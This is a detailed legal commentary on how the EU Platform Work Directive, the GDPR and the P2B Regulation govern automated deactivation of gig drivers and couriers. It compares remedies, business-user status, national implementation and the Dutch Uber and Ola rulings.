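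These articles provide procedural protection, which governs how a platform reaches a decision. The laws in Seattle and Australia provide substantive protection, which limits the reasons for which a platform may deactivate a worker. The directive's preamble cites the European Pillar of Social Rights, a 2017 statement of principles that promises redress for "unjustified dismissal". But none of the directive's articles requires a platform to show that a deactivation was justified.

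The platform must correct a decision only if it infringes the worker's rights. Recital 49 lists labour rights, non-discrimination and the protection of personal data as examples. The courier might therefore win by showing that customers gave lower ratings because of the courier's ethnic origin. The courier might also win by showing that the platform had counted another courier's ratings by mistake, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. It would be much harder to win by arguing that a minimum rating of 4.8 is too high.

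National dismissal law may supply the missing test for employees. Dutch law, for example, requires a reasonable ground for dismissal, and a judge might well decide that a rating of 4.78 is not one. Self-employed couriers depend largely on contract law, which may let the platform end the contract on notice without a good reason. The courier's employment status could therefore matter more than the quality of the review.

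Better procedure would not remove this difficulty. *A window of opportunity at risk*, a commentary on Germany's implementation of the directive, calls for meaningful explanations, human review and safeguards against "opaque deactivation". These would help a courier who does not know why the account is closed, but the courier with a rating of 4.78 already knows the reason.

### Going to court

Article 18 gives workers, including those whose contract has ended, a right to "timely, effective and impartial dispute resolution" and to redress, including compensation. Wray notes that states can provide this through courts, administrative bodies or out-of-court settlements. The directive does not require workers to use the platform's internal review first, although national law might.

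Workers can also claim compensation under the GDPR if the platform handled their data unlawfully. They have to show that they suffered damage, because the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach alone is not enough. A driver with regular weekly earnings could do this fairly easily, but a courier who worked irregularly might struggle to prove how much income a two-week block cost them.

Under Article 19, unions and other organisations with a legitimate interest can take part in any court or administrative procedure to enforce the directive. They can act for one worker or several. According to the preamble, group claims help people who could not afford to sue alone or who fear reprisals. Wray adds that many countries let unions represent workers only in labour courts, while civil courts usually hear disputes about data. A deactivation can involve both labour and data claims, so a union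 needs access to both kinds of court.

If the dispute is over whether a human really took the decision, the evidence that a platform must disclose under Article 21 could include the log of files the reviewer opened, the time spent on each and the instructions reviewers received. Member states must give courts the power to order disclosure of confidential evidence, but they do not have to give administrative authorities this power.

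The directive does not expressly require the platform to prove that a human made the decision, although its rules on employment status and retaliation shift the burden of proof to the platform. Article 10(5) has no similar rule, so national courts will have to decide what happens when the records are missing. They could find a platform's vague denial insufficient, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did with Uber.

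### Protection against retaliation

A worker may hesitate to ask for a review if the platform could respond by permanently closing the account. Article 22 requires states to protect workers and their representatives from adverse treatment after a complaint. Article 23 prohibits platforms from ending a contract, or taking equivalent action, because a worker exercised rights under the directive. The preamble confirms that this prohibition covers suspending an account.

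The ban also covers preparations for a dismissal. According to Wray, the Commission's expert group report gives looking for a replacement and shadow-banning as examples.

A worker who claims retaliation must establish facts from which a court may presume it, and the platform must then prove that it had another reason. Suppose a courier asks for a review of a one-day suspension, and ten days later the platform closes the account over ratings that have not changed for a year. The timing suggests retaliation, so the platform would have to explain why the ratings had become a problem. States do not have to shift the burden of proof where the court itself investigates the facts, and the shift does not normally apply in criminal proceedings.

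Article 23 sets the clearest substantive limit on deactivation in the directive. But a platform can defeat a claim under it by proving that it had another reason, and that reason does not have to be a good one.

### Regulators and penalties

Data protection authorities can punish breaches of the data protection rules in Articles 7 to 11 with GDPR-level fines. They can also order a company to change its practices, as the Italian authority did with Foodinho. It is less clear whether they could order a platform to reopen a particular worker's account.

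Wray expects labour inspectorates or similar bodies to handle matters beyond data protection. A complaint that software alone suspended an account should go to the data protection authority. If an employed courier complains that the platform ignored a notice period, a labour authority or court is better suited to hear it. Many cases will raise both kinds of issue, and Article 24 requires the authorities to cooperate and exchange information.

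States set their own penalties for other breaches of the directive. These must be effective, dissuasive and proportionate to the seriousness and duration of the breach and the number of workers affected. Wray's guide recommends linking fines to the platform's national or worldwide turnover, since a fixed amount that would ruin a small delivery firm might have little effect on Uber.

### Is a deactivation without a human void?

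The directive does not specify whether an automatic decision that breaches Article 10(5) is void or only gives the worker a right to compensation. For example, software might block a driver on 1 March in breach of the article, and an employee might examine the case and confirm the block on 5 March. If the automatic decision was void, the driver was entitled to work during those four days. If the driver has only a right to compensation, they have to prove a loss.

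The driver can argue that a suspension is invalid if no human decided it, because the directive requires that the decision "shall be taken by a human being". The platform can answer that the directive provides for correction and compensation but does not declare any decision void. EU law generally leaves such consequences to the member states, as long as the remedy is effective and no less favourable than the remedy for similar breaches of national law. A state could therefore probably either treat the suspension as void or limit the remedy to correction and compensation.

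The platform might also claim that the employee corrected the breach by confirming the block. That is reasonable for the period after 5 March, if the employee really decided, but it does not justify the earlier four days. For those days, the platform could argue that an employee would have suspended the driver anyway, so the software caused no loss. If courts accepted this argument whenever the evidence of fraud was strong, platforms would pay little in individual claims over automatic blocks, and deterrence would depend mainly on fines.

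General national law may give the driver more protection. In Germany, a legal act that breaches a statutory prohibition is void unless the statute implies otherwise. Notice ending an employment contract must also be in writing on paper, so a dismissal that the platform sends only through its app is void even if a human made the decision. These rules help more against contract termination than against a temporary block, because the driver still needs somebody to switch the account back on.

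The Dutch rulings under the GDPR do not settle the question either. The Amsterdam District Court annulled deactivations only in the case Uber did not defend, and the Court of Appeal ordered Uber to provide information but not to reopen accounts.

It is also unclear which remedy the four new national laws provide. Until the Court of Justice rules on this, a driver's lawyer would do best to ask for both an order to reopen the account and compensation for lost earnings.

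## Do self-employed drivers have the same rights?

Self-employed drivers have the same right to a human decision as employed drivers, because Article 10(5) of the directive protects every person performing platform work. But they may not have the rights to an explanation, written reasons and a review, because Article 11(5) removes these from "business users", which the EU defined in 2019 as people and companies that sell to consumers through online platforms.

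A ride-hailing driver may or may not be a "business user" as the P2B Regulation defines the term, depending partly on how courts apply a 2017 judgment about Uber. The European Commission has proposed to repeal the regulation.

### Why the directive treats business users differently

Recital 54 of the EU directive explains that the rules on algorithmic management cover self-employed people because automated systems affect their personal data and their chances of earning money in much the same way as they affect employees. The recital therefore extends the "review of significant decisions" to them, but adds that the P2B Regulation's provisions on human review should prevail for business users. Recital 49 makes the same point. The legislators seem to have thought that business users already had a complaints procedure and did not need another.

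That reason does not fully justify Article 11(5). The recitals mention only human review, but Article 11(5) also removes the right to an explanation, the contact person and the written reasons. The drafters may have meant all of Article 11, since its title is "Human review". A driver could argue that the P2B Regulation can prevail only where it has a rule on the same subject, and that it has none on contact persons. But under Article 11(5) the whole article "shall not apply", and a recital cannot override that.

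The P2B Regulation does not actually guarantee human review. It requires platforms to consider complaints, but not to have a person do so.

Business users keep their other rights under the directive. The platform must still tell them its grounds for deactivation in advance, and they can take their ratings to another platform. They also keep their GDPR rights. But the directive's Article 10(5) requires a human to make the decision, and on the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's narrow reading, the GDPR does not then entitle them to an explanation of the software's logic. Unlike an employed driver, a business user could not rely on Article 11 of the directive instead.

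### What the P2B Regulation offers instead

The European Union's P2B Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), has applied directly in every member state since July 2020. Platforms must state in their terms the grounds on which they may restrict, suspend or end their service to a business user. Article 4 governs these decisions, and Article 11 requires an internal complaints system.

| | Article 11 of the directive | P2B Regulation |
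|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Any decision that software took or supported | No general right |
| Human contact | A trained contact person with authority | None required |
| Reasons for a suspension | In writing, by the day it takes effect | In lasting form, by the time it takes effect |
| Reasons for closing an account | In writing, by the day it takes effect | 30 days before it takes effect, with exceptions |
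| Review | Written reply within two weeks | Individual reply within a "reasonable time frame" |
| Correction | Required if the decision infringed the person's rights, or compensation if correction is impossible | Prompt reinstatement if the platform revokes its decision |
| Mediation | None required | The platform must name at least two mediators and pay a reasonable share of the cost |
| Small platforms | Covered | Exempt from the rules on complaints and mediation |

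The notice period is the main advantage for business users. Suppose a platform decides on 1 April to close a driver's account because of low ratings. Under the directive, it can close the account that day if it also sends written reasons. Under the P2B Regulation, it must send the reasons and then wait until 1 May. A driver who earns €600 a week would make about €2,600 in that time and could contest the decision while still working.

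The P2B duty to give reasons covers both software-assisted and purely human decisions, the latter of which may fall outside Article 11 of the directive. P2B also requires platforms to publish figures on complaints, including how many they receive, how long complaints take to process and what the outcomes are. The directive has no equivalent requirement, although such figures would help unions see how often platforms reverse their decisions.

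But a platform might get around the notice period by suspending the driver on 1 April and ending the contract on 1 May. The regulation allows a suspension to start as soon as the platform gives its reasons. A court could treat this as an attempt to avoid the 30 days' notice, but the regulation does not expressly forbid it.

A temporary block on a driver's entire account also does not fit neatly into Article 4. Article 4(1) covers suspending "individual goods or services", such as one product in an online shop, and Article 4(2) covers permanently ending the whole service. But a driver usually offers only one service, so suspending it should fall under Article 4(1).

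### When a business user gets no notice or no reasons

The 30-day notice period does not apply if:

- the law obliges the platform to end the service sooner;
- national law lets the platform end the contract immediately for an imperative reason;
- the platform can show that the business user repeatedly broke its terms.

The preamble to the EU regulation mentions fraud and safety among the situations where these exceptions may apply. Drivers accused of fraud, like those in the Dutch deactivation cases, would therefore probably lose their accounts without notice. The platform would still have to send them reasons "without undue delay", but could do so after blocking their accounts.

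A self-employed driver who repeatedly breaks the platform's terms can also lose the right to reasons. A platform might write a minimum rating into its terms and argue that a driver who stayed below it for several months had broken them repeatedly. The driver could reply that a low rating does not prove a breach of contract. An employed driver would not need this argument, because Article 11 of the directive requires platforms to give reasons even to people who have repeatedly broken the rules.

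The P2B Regulation exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million from having to provide an internal complaints procedure. This could matter for local taxi and delivery apps. A business user on an exempt app has no right to such a procedure under the regulation, while an employed driver can still demand a review under the directive.

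### Does Elite Taxi take drivers outside the P2B Regulation?

A business user is a person or company that uses an "online intermediation service" to offer goods or services to consumers as part of a trade or profession. The regulation defines this as an information society service that helps business users and consumers start direct transactions, and that the platform provides under a contract with the business user. An information society service is one that a company normally provides for payment, at a distance, by electronic means and at the customer's individual request.

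In December 2017, in *Elite Taxi* (C-434/15), the Court of Justice of the European Union classified Uber's service in Barcelona as part of a transport service rather than an information society service. A taxi drivers' association had sued over UberPop, through which people without taxi licences drove passengers in their own cars. Uber argued that it only connected drivers with passengers. The court found that the app was indispensable to both. It also found that Uber had decisive influence over the conditions of the rides, because it set at least the maximum fare, collected the money, and exercised some control over drivers' conduct, which could lead to their exclusion from the platform.

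If the same reasoning applies to the P2B Regulation, Uber does not provide an online intermediation service and its drivers are not business users. Article 11(5) would then not affect them, and self-employed drivers would have the same rights to an explanation, reasons and a review as employed ones. The wording strongly supports this reading, because the regulation refers to the current version of the definition that the court applied in *Elite Taxi*. The legislators adopted the regulation 18 months after the judgment and did not write a different definition for transport apps.

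On the opposite reading, self-employed drivers can be business users. *Elite Taxi* concerned amateur drivers, while many Uber drivers today are licensed professionals who could find passengers in other ways. The court also reached a different result in 2020 in *Star Taxi App* (C-62/19), holding that a Romanian app was an information society service. The app connected passengers with licensed taxi drivers but did not set or collect the fare or control the drivers' conduct.

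The legislators evidently expected some platform workers to be business users. The P2B Regulation required the Commission to check whether the definition of a business user encouraged bogus self-employment, a check that would have been pointless if the definition could never cover people who sell their labour. The directive's preamble also describes the regulation as protecting self-employed people in platform work, "provided that they are considered to be business users", a condition that leaves open who qualifies.

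A platform could add that Article 11(5) would have no purpose if it excluded nobody. But it could still exclude cleaners on a platform where customers choose from a list of profiles and cleaners set their own prices. Such a platform might organise the work enough to come under the directive without controlling it as closely as Uber controlled rides in Barcelona.

The *Elite Taxi* reading is therefore more convincing for an app that sets fares and disciplines drivers than for one that only passes bookings to licensed taxis. A platform that wants to avoid Article 11 would have to argue that it is only an intermediary, and would then owe its drivers notice and a complaints procedure under the P2B Regulation, subject to the exceptions. It cannot consistently deny both sets of rights, because Article 11(5) uses the P2B Regulation's definition. A driver's lawyer can claim under both laws and let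 the court decide which one applies.

In countries that have not implemented the directive, such as the Netherlands, a self-employed driver would currently benefit, by contrast, from being a business user, because the P2B Regulation already applies there. If *Elite Taxi* excludes that driver from the regulation, they have neither its notice period nor an enforceable right under Article 11 of the directive, and must rely on the GDPR and national law.

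### Couriers, online workers and fleet drivers

Other parts of the definition exclude some people regardless of how the courts interpret *Elite Taxi*. A business user must offer goods or services to consumers, meaning individuals acting outside their trade or profession. Someone who labels images for technology companies through an online platform has only business customers, so Article 11(5) does not apply. Food couriers are harder to classify because, although the customer receives the meal, the courier may be providing the delivery service to the restaurant or the platform.

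The regulation also requires a contract between the platform and the business user. A driver whose only contract is with a fleet company does not meet that condition, although the fleet company might. That driver should therefore keep the rights in Article 11 even if a court decides that self-employed drivers with direct contracts are business users.

### What FNV v Uber means for drivers' rights

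Employees of a platform are not business users, because they do not sell their services to consumers on their own account. A driver can therefore gain the Article 11 rights by showing that they are really an employee of the platform. The outcome may differ from driver to driver, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's ruling of 27 January 2026 in *FNV v Uber* shows.

FNV, a Dutch trade union, wanted the court to treat all Uber drivers as employees covered by the taxi sector's collective agreement. The Amsterdam District Court had ruled in 2021 that the drivers were employees. The Court of Appeal reversed that judgment and ruled that each driver's status depends on their individual circumstances, according to DutchNews.nl's *Uber drivers may or may not be employees, appeal court rules* (2026). Several drivers had joined the appeal on Uber's side, and the court found that all of them were self-employed.

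Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026) summarises why the court found the drivers to be self-employed. They had invested in their own cars, chose their hours, could refuse rides and bore financial risks. Many also worked for several platforms. The court followed a 2025 ruling in which the Dutch Supreme Court held that no single factor takes priority and that entrepreneurship must count fully in the assessment. Other Uber drivers could still be employees if their situation is different. DutchNews.nl reported at the time that FNV was considering an appeal to the Supreme Court.

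The ruling does not establish that the self-employed drivers are business users. They run their own businesses, which satisfies one part of the definition, but the case was about employment law and did not settle whether Uber provides an online intermediation service. If Uber closed three drivers' accounts on the same day after the Netherlands implemented the directive, the drivers' rights could differ as follows.

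| | Employee | Self-employed, not a business user | Self-employed business user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation, reasons and review under Article 11 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notice and complaints under the P2B Regulation | No | No | Yes, with exceptions |
| Protection under national dismissal law | Yes | Normally no | Normally no |

The two self-employed drivers would not work through the same app under the same contract, because whether a driver counts as a business user depends mainly on the kind of service the platform provides. But an employee and a self-employed driver could well both work for Uber. The largest difference between their rights might be that dismissal law can require a good reason for closing the employee's account.

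The directive's presumption of employment did not yet apply when the Amsterdam court ruled. It could change who wins such cases, because signs of direction and control will shift the burden of proof to the platform. The directive's preamble lists punitive measures among the possible signs of control, so a record of suspensions for refusing rides could help a driver. Uber could respond with the facts that persuaded the Amsterdam judges, such as drivers' investment in their cars and their work for competitors.

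*The EU Platform Work Directive* (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026), an article for the law firm Linklaters, reports that France reached a similar conclusion on Uber drivers in July 2025. Uber is therefore likely to keep many self-employed drivers in Europe, and the scope of Article 11(5) will matter to them.

### What happens to Article 11(5) if the P2B Regulation goes?

The Digital Omnibus would repeal the P2B Regulation as well as loosen Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes the P2B rules as outdated and superseded by newer laws, mainly the Digital Services Act, on content and online marketplaces, and the Digital Markets Act, on the largest technology companies.

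The repeal would take effect in stages. The Commission would keep the definition of a business user, the rules on suspension and complaints, and member states' duty to enforce them until 31 December 2032, according to the *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*, an informal position paper by Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands. Article 11(5) would therefore work as it does now until then. Business users would lose some related protections sooner, including the right to mediation and the rule that platforms must state their grounds for suspension in their terms.

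After 2032, Article 11(5) would refer to a definition that no longer existed. If nobody had amended the directive by then, a court could read the reference in two ways:

- The exclusion lapses, because nobody can be a business user under a repealed regulation, and all self-employed people gain the rights in Article 11.
- The old definition survives for the purposes of the directive, and business users remain excluded from Article 11 although their P2B rights have gone.

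The purpose of the exclusion favours the drivers. According to the recitals, business users fall outside Article 11 because the P2B provisions prevail, which they cannot do once repealed. But platforms could point out that legislators often refer to a definition to save space, and that its meaning survives the repeal of the law that contained it. National laws could add to the confusion if some copy the definition and others only refer to it.

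Legislators could easily prevent this by amending Article 11(5), and the Commission's review of the directive, due by December 2029, would be a natural time to do so. The Digital Markets Act has the same problem because it also borrows definitions from the P2B Regulation. *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (Göhsl, 2026) argues that legislators would have to renegotiate the Digital Markets Act first.

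The four governments oppose a full repeal and want permanent protection for business users. They warn that without the 30-day notice period, businesses could not prepare for a termination or challenge it before it took effect. They argue that the Digital Services Act would not fill the gap because its complaints procedure covers only illegal content and alleged breaches of a platform's terms. The act also applies only to information society services, so a driver who relied on it would face the *Elite Taxi* problem again.

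Their objections seem to have had some effect. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May 2026, would amend the P2B Regulation instead of repealing it. It would delete the rules on mediation and on court action by representative organisations, but keep those on terms, suspension, ranking and complaints, apparently with no end date. Its preamble cites the Platform Work Directive as a reason to keep them. Article 11(5) would then continue to exclude business users indefinitely.

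The P2B provisions may have changed between the May draft and the Council's final negotiating position. Until the Council and the Parliament agree on a text, the P2B Regulation remains fully in force.

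## Would the directive have helped the Uber and Ola drivers?

Most of the drivers who sued Uber and Ola in Amsterdam drove in Britain, so they could not rely on the directive if the same thing happened to them today. The directive would help a driver in the EU if software blocked their account or the platform gave no reasons, and it might help them get the account back. It would do much less to settle the hardest dispute in the litigation, which was how much Uber's risk team actually contributed to the decisions.

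### The directive follows the work, and the GDPR follows the company

Under Article 1, the European Union directive applies only to platform work performed in the Union, wherever the platform is established and whatever law governs the contract. A platform run from California must therefore have a human decide whether to suspend a courier in Milan. The directive does not cover a driver in Manchester, even if the platform is run from Amsterdam.

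Of the ten claimants in the two deactivation cases, eight came from Britain, one was Dutch, and one came from Portugal. The drivers in the Ola and data-access cases also worked in Britain.

Britain left the EU in January 2020, but EU law still applied there until the end of that year. If the directive had existed then, it could have covered Abdifatah Abdalla, the London driver whom Uber dismissed in 2020. Because EU law no longer applies in Britain, the directive could not cover a London driver dismissed in 2026.

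The GDPR reached the British drivers because it covers companies established in the EU. Stichting WIE International, the foundation behind the 2026 collective action, relies on this rule against Uber B.V. in Amsterdam and includes British drivers in its claim. It relies on a different rule against Uber's American parent, one for companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. That rule does not easily cover a driver in Manchester, who is outside the EU, so the British part of the claim probably depends on the Dutch company's role.

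The 171 French drivers whose complaints led to the AP's fine worked in the EU, so the territorial limit would not exclude them. But France has not yet implemented the directive.

### Why a late directive does not bind Uber

Under the EU treaties, a directive binds the member states, and Article 32 addresses this one to them. The Court of Justice has long refused to let one private party enforce a directive against another. In *Faccini Dori* (1994), a woman had signed up at Milan's central station for an English correspondence course and then tried to cancel. An EU directive gave consumers a right to cancel, but Italy had not implemented it, so she could not rely on it against the company that sold the course.

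People can sometimes rely on a sufficiently clear provision of a directive against the state, because a government should not benefit from its own failure to pass a law. That reasoning does not apply to a private company, which is not responsible for the delay. A Dutch driver therefore cannot ordinarily use Article 10(5) against Uber until the Netherlands has implemented it, however clear the article is.

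Although the Netherlands missed the 2 December deadline, its judges have since had to interpret existing Dutch law in line with the directive as far as possible. Dutch contract law requires parties to treat each other reasonably and fairly, and a driver could argue that Uber breaches this standard by suspending an account without anyone looking at the case. Uber could reply that the judge would in effect be creating the human-decision rule. A court has some freedom in interpreting such an open standard, but it cannot give a national law a meaning that contradicts its wording.

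The driver could also sue the Dutch state, though few drivers would do so over a week's lost earnings. In *Francovich* (1991), the Court of Justice held that a state may have to compensate people who lose money because it failed to implement a directive. The driver would have to show that the directive was meant to give them a right, that the breach was sufficiently serious and that it caused the loss. Failing to pass any law by the deadline is serious enough. Causation is harder to prove, because the state could argue that an employee would have suspended the driver anyway.

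For now, the GDPR is the more practical protection. It needs no implementing law, and it lets drivers ask for their data, complain to the AP and claim compensation. The AP interprets Article 22 as already prohibiting most automatic blocks. That interpretation could change if Uber wins its appeal against the fine, so Dutch drivers' protection is less secure than it would be if Article 10(5) were implemented.

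### Which countries were ready in December 2026?

Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania implemented the directive on time. About ten more countries had completed consultations or published work plans, according to Haász (2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive. Those parts may not include the human-decision rule, so drivers in those three countries would have to check whether it had been implemented.

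On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times reported. The Commission can take late countries to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. Simet and Bacciarelli cite Germany, which the court fined €34 million in 2025 for being late to implement a directive on whistle-blowers. The threat of a fine may speed governments up, but drivers who lose income in the meantime receive none of the money.

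### What the Dutch bill would change

The Dutch law matters to Uber drivers in other countries too, because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. The Dutch government published a draft Platform Work Act on 29 June 2026, according to Global Workplace Insider's *The Platform Work Act implementing the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The public could comment until 24 August. The government had already accepted that it would miss the deadline for implementing the directive, according to *Draft legislation open for public consultation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Houthoff. It is unclear whether the government has since revised the draft or sent it to parliament.

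Under Article 8(6) of the Dutch government's draft *Wet platformwerk*, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or end a person's contract or account, or take a decision with comparable adverse effects. Global Workplace Insider calls this a requirement for "human review", but that description is too weak because a review can follow an automatic block.

The draft does not define a human decision or require the person who makes it to have any particular training or authority. Houthoff's account of the bill and its explanatory memorandum focuses on the presumption of employment and does not mention the Uber or Ola rulings. Unless the government adds a standard, Dutch courts will have to decide whether the test they applied to Uber's risk team in 2023 also applies to the new rule.

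The draft also copies the directive's deadline for correcting a mistake, which can pass before the worker has asked for a review. It requires written reasons only when an automated system took or supported the decision, even if the decision was to refuse payment, whereas the directive's wording seems to require them for any refusal of payment.

#### Which country's law would apply to Uber?

The draft's rules on algorithmic management apply to platforms with their main or only EU establishment in the Netherlands. This follows the GDPR, under which the AP is Uber's lead supervisor. A driver in Portugal could therefore benefit from the Dutch human-decision rule even if Portugal's own law came later. The draft would not cover British drivers, because it defines platform work as work performed in an EU member state.

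The same provision could leave some people in the Netherlands without protection. Bolt, one of Uber's competitors, has its headquarters in Estonia. If the Dutch rules on algorithmic management apply only to platforms based in the Netherlands, a Bolt driver in Amsterdam would have to rely on Estonian law, which might cover only work in Estonia. The provision might instead be meant to add to the protection of people who work in the Netherlands, but the draft does not make this clear. The directive protects everyone who does platform work in the EU, so the government would need to close any gap.

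#### The presumption of employment

The draft also contains the directive's presumption of employment for people whose work a platform directs and controls. According to DLA Piper's *Draft legislative proposal for the Platform Work Act open for consultation*, the explanatory memorandum lists five criteria, and Houthoff reports that meeting two is enough. The criteria include influencing pay and distributing work. Uber's software does both, so its drivers would probably benefit from the presumption.

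The presumption would apply only from the day the Dutch law takes effect, as Eurofound's *Netherlands* (2026) also notes, but the directive sets 2 December 2026 as the starting date for existing contracts. A driver whom Uber deactivated between the two dates might have to prove employment without the presumption, even though the delay was the government's fault.

### The eight issues compared

The comparison below assumes that a driver with the same complaint works in an EU country that has implemented the directive correctly. It also assumes that the driver is not a business user, because Article 11 does not apply to business users.

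| Issue | What happened under the GDPR | What the directive would add | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic temporary block | The district court allowed it; the AP later found such blocks unlawful | A human must decide before the block | Changes the district court's result |
| Closure after a risk-team check | Three drivers won on appeal and one lost | A human must take the decision | Changes only the argument |
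| Closure for low ratings | The AP found it unlawful | No exceptions, but no limit on the rating a platform may require | Changes only the argument |
| Ola's scores and deductions | The courts ordered Ola to explain them | An explanation even if a human was involved | Changes only the argument |
| Missing reasons | Three drivers won information in 2023; the fourth did not | Written reasons by the day of closure | Changes the result |
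| Missing hearing | The lack of contact counted against Uber | A discussion only after the decision | Changes nothing before closure |
| Proving human involvement | Uber's general description was not enough | Courts can order disclosure, but the burden does not shift | Changes only the argument |
| Reinstatement | The Court of Appeal did not order it | A duty to correct decisions that infringe rights | Changes the result, perhaps briefly |

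### The automatic block

The directive makes the clearest difference here. Uber told the district court in 2021 that its software imposed these blocks on its own. Under Article 10(5), that statement would amount to admitting a breach, however short the blocks were. The drivers would not have needed any evidence from inside the company to prove it.

The rule might not have kept the drivers working, because an employee could have suspended them based on the same fraud signal.

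The AP reached the same result under the GDPR, so the directive would not have changed its finding. Under the directive, however, Uber could not have argued that its blocks were too brief to matter. The judges hearing Uber's appeal cannot apply the directive to blocks between 2018 and 2022, so they will still have to consider that argument.

### The risk team's decision

Permanent closure for fraud is a harder test of the directive because Uber employees were involved in the process. The Court of Appeal asked whether the team in Kraków had influenced the outcome. Under Article 10(5), a court would ask whether the team had taken the decision. It would probably look at much the same evidence, such as what the employees read and whether they ever disagreed with the software. The three drivers who won would probably win again, and the fourth would probably lose again because Uber had interviewed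 that driver.

If a court read Article 10(5) literally, Uber might win all four cases under the directive, since two employees had approved every closure. The drivers could still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, because the directive preserves rights under other EU laws. The new rule therefore could not leave them worse off than they were in 2023.

The directive would help the drivers if Uber relied on the GDPR's contract exception. Article 10(5) of the directive has no such exception, so Uber would have had no argument left about the breach once the judges had found that the human reviews were symbolic.

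### Low ratings

For closures over low ratings, the directive confirms what the AP has already decided, and spares the driver any argument about the GDPR's exceptions.

Uber could have complied at very little cost. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, or about one every three days. If that figure is right, a single employee could have studied each file for hours. The employee could have noticed when a few ratings were unfair, but would have been little help to a driver who was simply below the limit.

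Article 9 requires advance disclosure, which would have helped the drivers earlier in the process, since the AP found that Uber had told its drivers too little about its automated decisions.

### Ola's scores and deductions

The Ola drivers wanted to know how software affected their work and pay, so Article 11 matters more to them than the human-decision rule. Under that article, they could ask for an explanation of any decision that a fraud score had supported, without proving that the decision was fully automated.

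The directive's definition of automated decision-making systems covers only decisions that "significantly affect" people, but it lists access to assignments and the pricing of individual jobs as examples. Those examples would have been useful in the Uber data-access case, where the district court had thought the influence of Uber's matching system insignificant. A platform could still dispute whether a particular score has a significant effect, but it would be hard to argue that distributing work is generally unimportant.

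If Ola's deductions from a driver's earnings count as refusing to pay for work, the directive would require Ola to send written reasons by the day each deduction takes effect. The driver would not have to go to court to learn why the money was missing. But the directive probably lets software make small deductions, while Article 22 of the GDPR may prohibit this if the deductions affect the driver significantly. A driver who wanted a deduction reversed would therefore still have a better claim under the GDPR.

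### Reasons and a hearing

The directive would have entitled all four drivers in the Uber deactivation case to written reasons on the day they lost their accounts. Under the GDPR, three of them won an order for information only on appeal, and the fourth never got an explanation of the software's logic. The directive would have required reasons even if software had only supported the decision, as Uber's did by detecting the suspected fraud.

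A right to reasons does not guarantee that a company will give them. Uber withheld information even when doing so cost it €4,000 a day. Under the directive, though, a driver could point to missing reasons as a breach on the first day, without proving anything about Uber's reviewers, and a regulator could fine the company for the omission alone.

The directive would not have given the drivers a hearing before Uber closed their accounts, only a discussion with a contact person afterwards.

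A platform might also cite this later conversation with its contact person as proof that people were involved. The conversation would show that somebody had explained or reconsidered the decision, but not that a human had made it. The Court of Appeal did treat Uber's interview with the fourth driver as a sign of real human intervention, but it did so because the interview took place before the deactivation.

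### Proving that a human decided

The directive leaves the burden of proof on this point to national procedure, so a court elsewhere in the EU might require more evidence from the driver than the Amsterdam appeal judges did.

Article 21, which lets courts order disclosure, would have given the drivers a better chance of obtaining evidence about the Kraków team's work. Such evidence might have changed the 2021 ruling, in which the district court relied on Uber's description of its own process. It could also have helped Uber in 2023 if it had shown that the reviews were careful.

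The Dutch government's draft has no separate rule on disclosure, so drivers would have to rely on the general rules of Dutch civil procedure. The draft also omits the directive's rule that shifts the burden of proof to the platform in retaliation cases. Existing Dutch law might fill either gap, but a driver's lawyer would have to establish that it does.

### Getting the account back

The Court of Appeal gave the three successful drivers only a right to information, while Article 11(3) of the directive would require Uber to correct a decision that infringed their rights. If no human had really decided to close their accounts, the obvious correction would be to reopen them.

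Uber could then ask an employee to examine the same evidence properly and close the accounts again. Reinstatement would most help drivers a careful employee would have cleared. Drivers the employee still suspected might return to work for only a few days.

The Dutch draft could make that first correction easier to get. It would let the AP order a platform to take specific steps to comply with the rules on algorithmic management, and that wording seems to cover an order to reopen an account. A driver could then complain to the AP instead of paying for a court case, although the AP would not have to take up every complaint.

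A driver with an employment contract could also challenge the reason for dismissal under national law. Dutch courts have found that Deliveroo riders are employees, as are cleaners at Helpling, a home-cleaning platform, according to WageIndicator's *Legal rights and the labour market in the Dutch context*. Uber drivers still have to establish their employment status case by case.

Reopening Abdalla's account would not have restored his licence, because he needed a separate court order against Transport for London to get it back. The directive requires a platform to correct its own decision, but does not expressly require it to tell others that an accusation was wrong. A driver in the EU could claim compensation for the resulting loss, but would have to prove that the unlawful deactivation caused it.

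### The collective action over pay and rides

Much of the drivers' dispute with Uber is about issues other than account decisions, as the WIE International action shows. The foundation challenges automated pay and ride allocation, and alleges that Uber trained its algorithms on drivers' personal data without a valid legal basis. It wants Uber to stop these practices, destroy the data used for its pricing and allocation models, and compensate the drivers.

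Oxera, an economics consultancy, made a preliminary estimate of the alleged losses from trip data that drivers had obtained from Uber. In the Dutch data, 48 per cent of drivers had come to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7 per cent had lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year. The foundation bringing the claim commissioned these figures, and drivers who ask for their data may not be typical. Just over half of the drivers in the Dutch data did not lose income overall, which Uber will probably emphasise.

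A loss of €7,508 is about what a driver who earns €600 a week would lose in a twelve-and-a-half-week suspension. Article 10(5) would clearly require a human to decide on that suspension. But if the same driver lost the money over 2,500 trips, the average loss would be about €3 a trip, and no single fare would be as harmful as a suspension. The rule refers to a "decision" of equivalent detriment, which makes it difficult to add thousands of small decisions together.

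The drivers could instead point to Uber's decision to introduce the pricing system, which affected their income all at once. But Uber's managers presumably made that decision, so a human had already decided. Requiring a person to approve each fare would also be impractical, and the directive's separate rules on pay suggest that lawmakers did not intend this.

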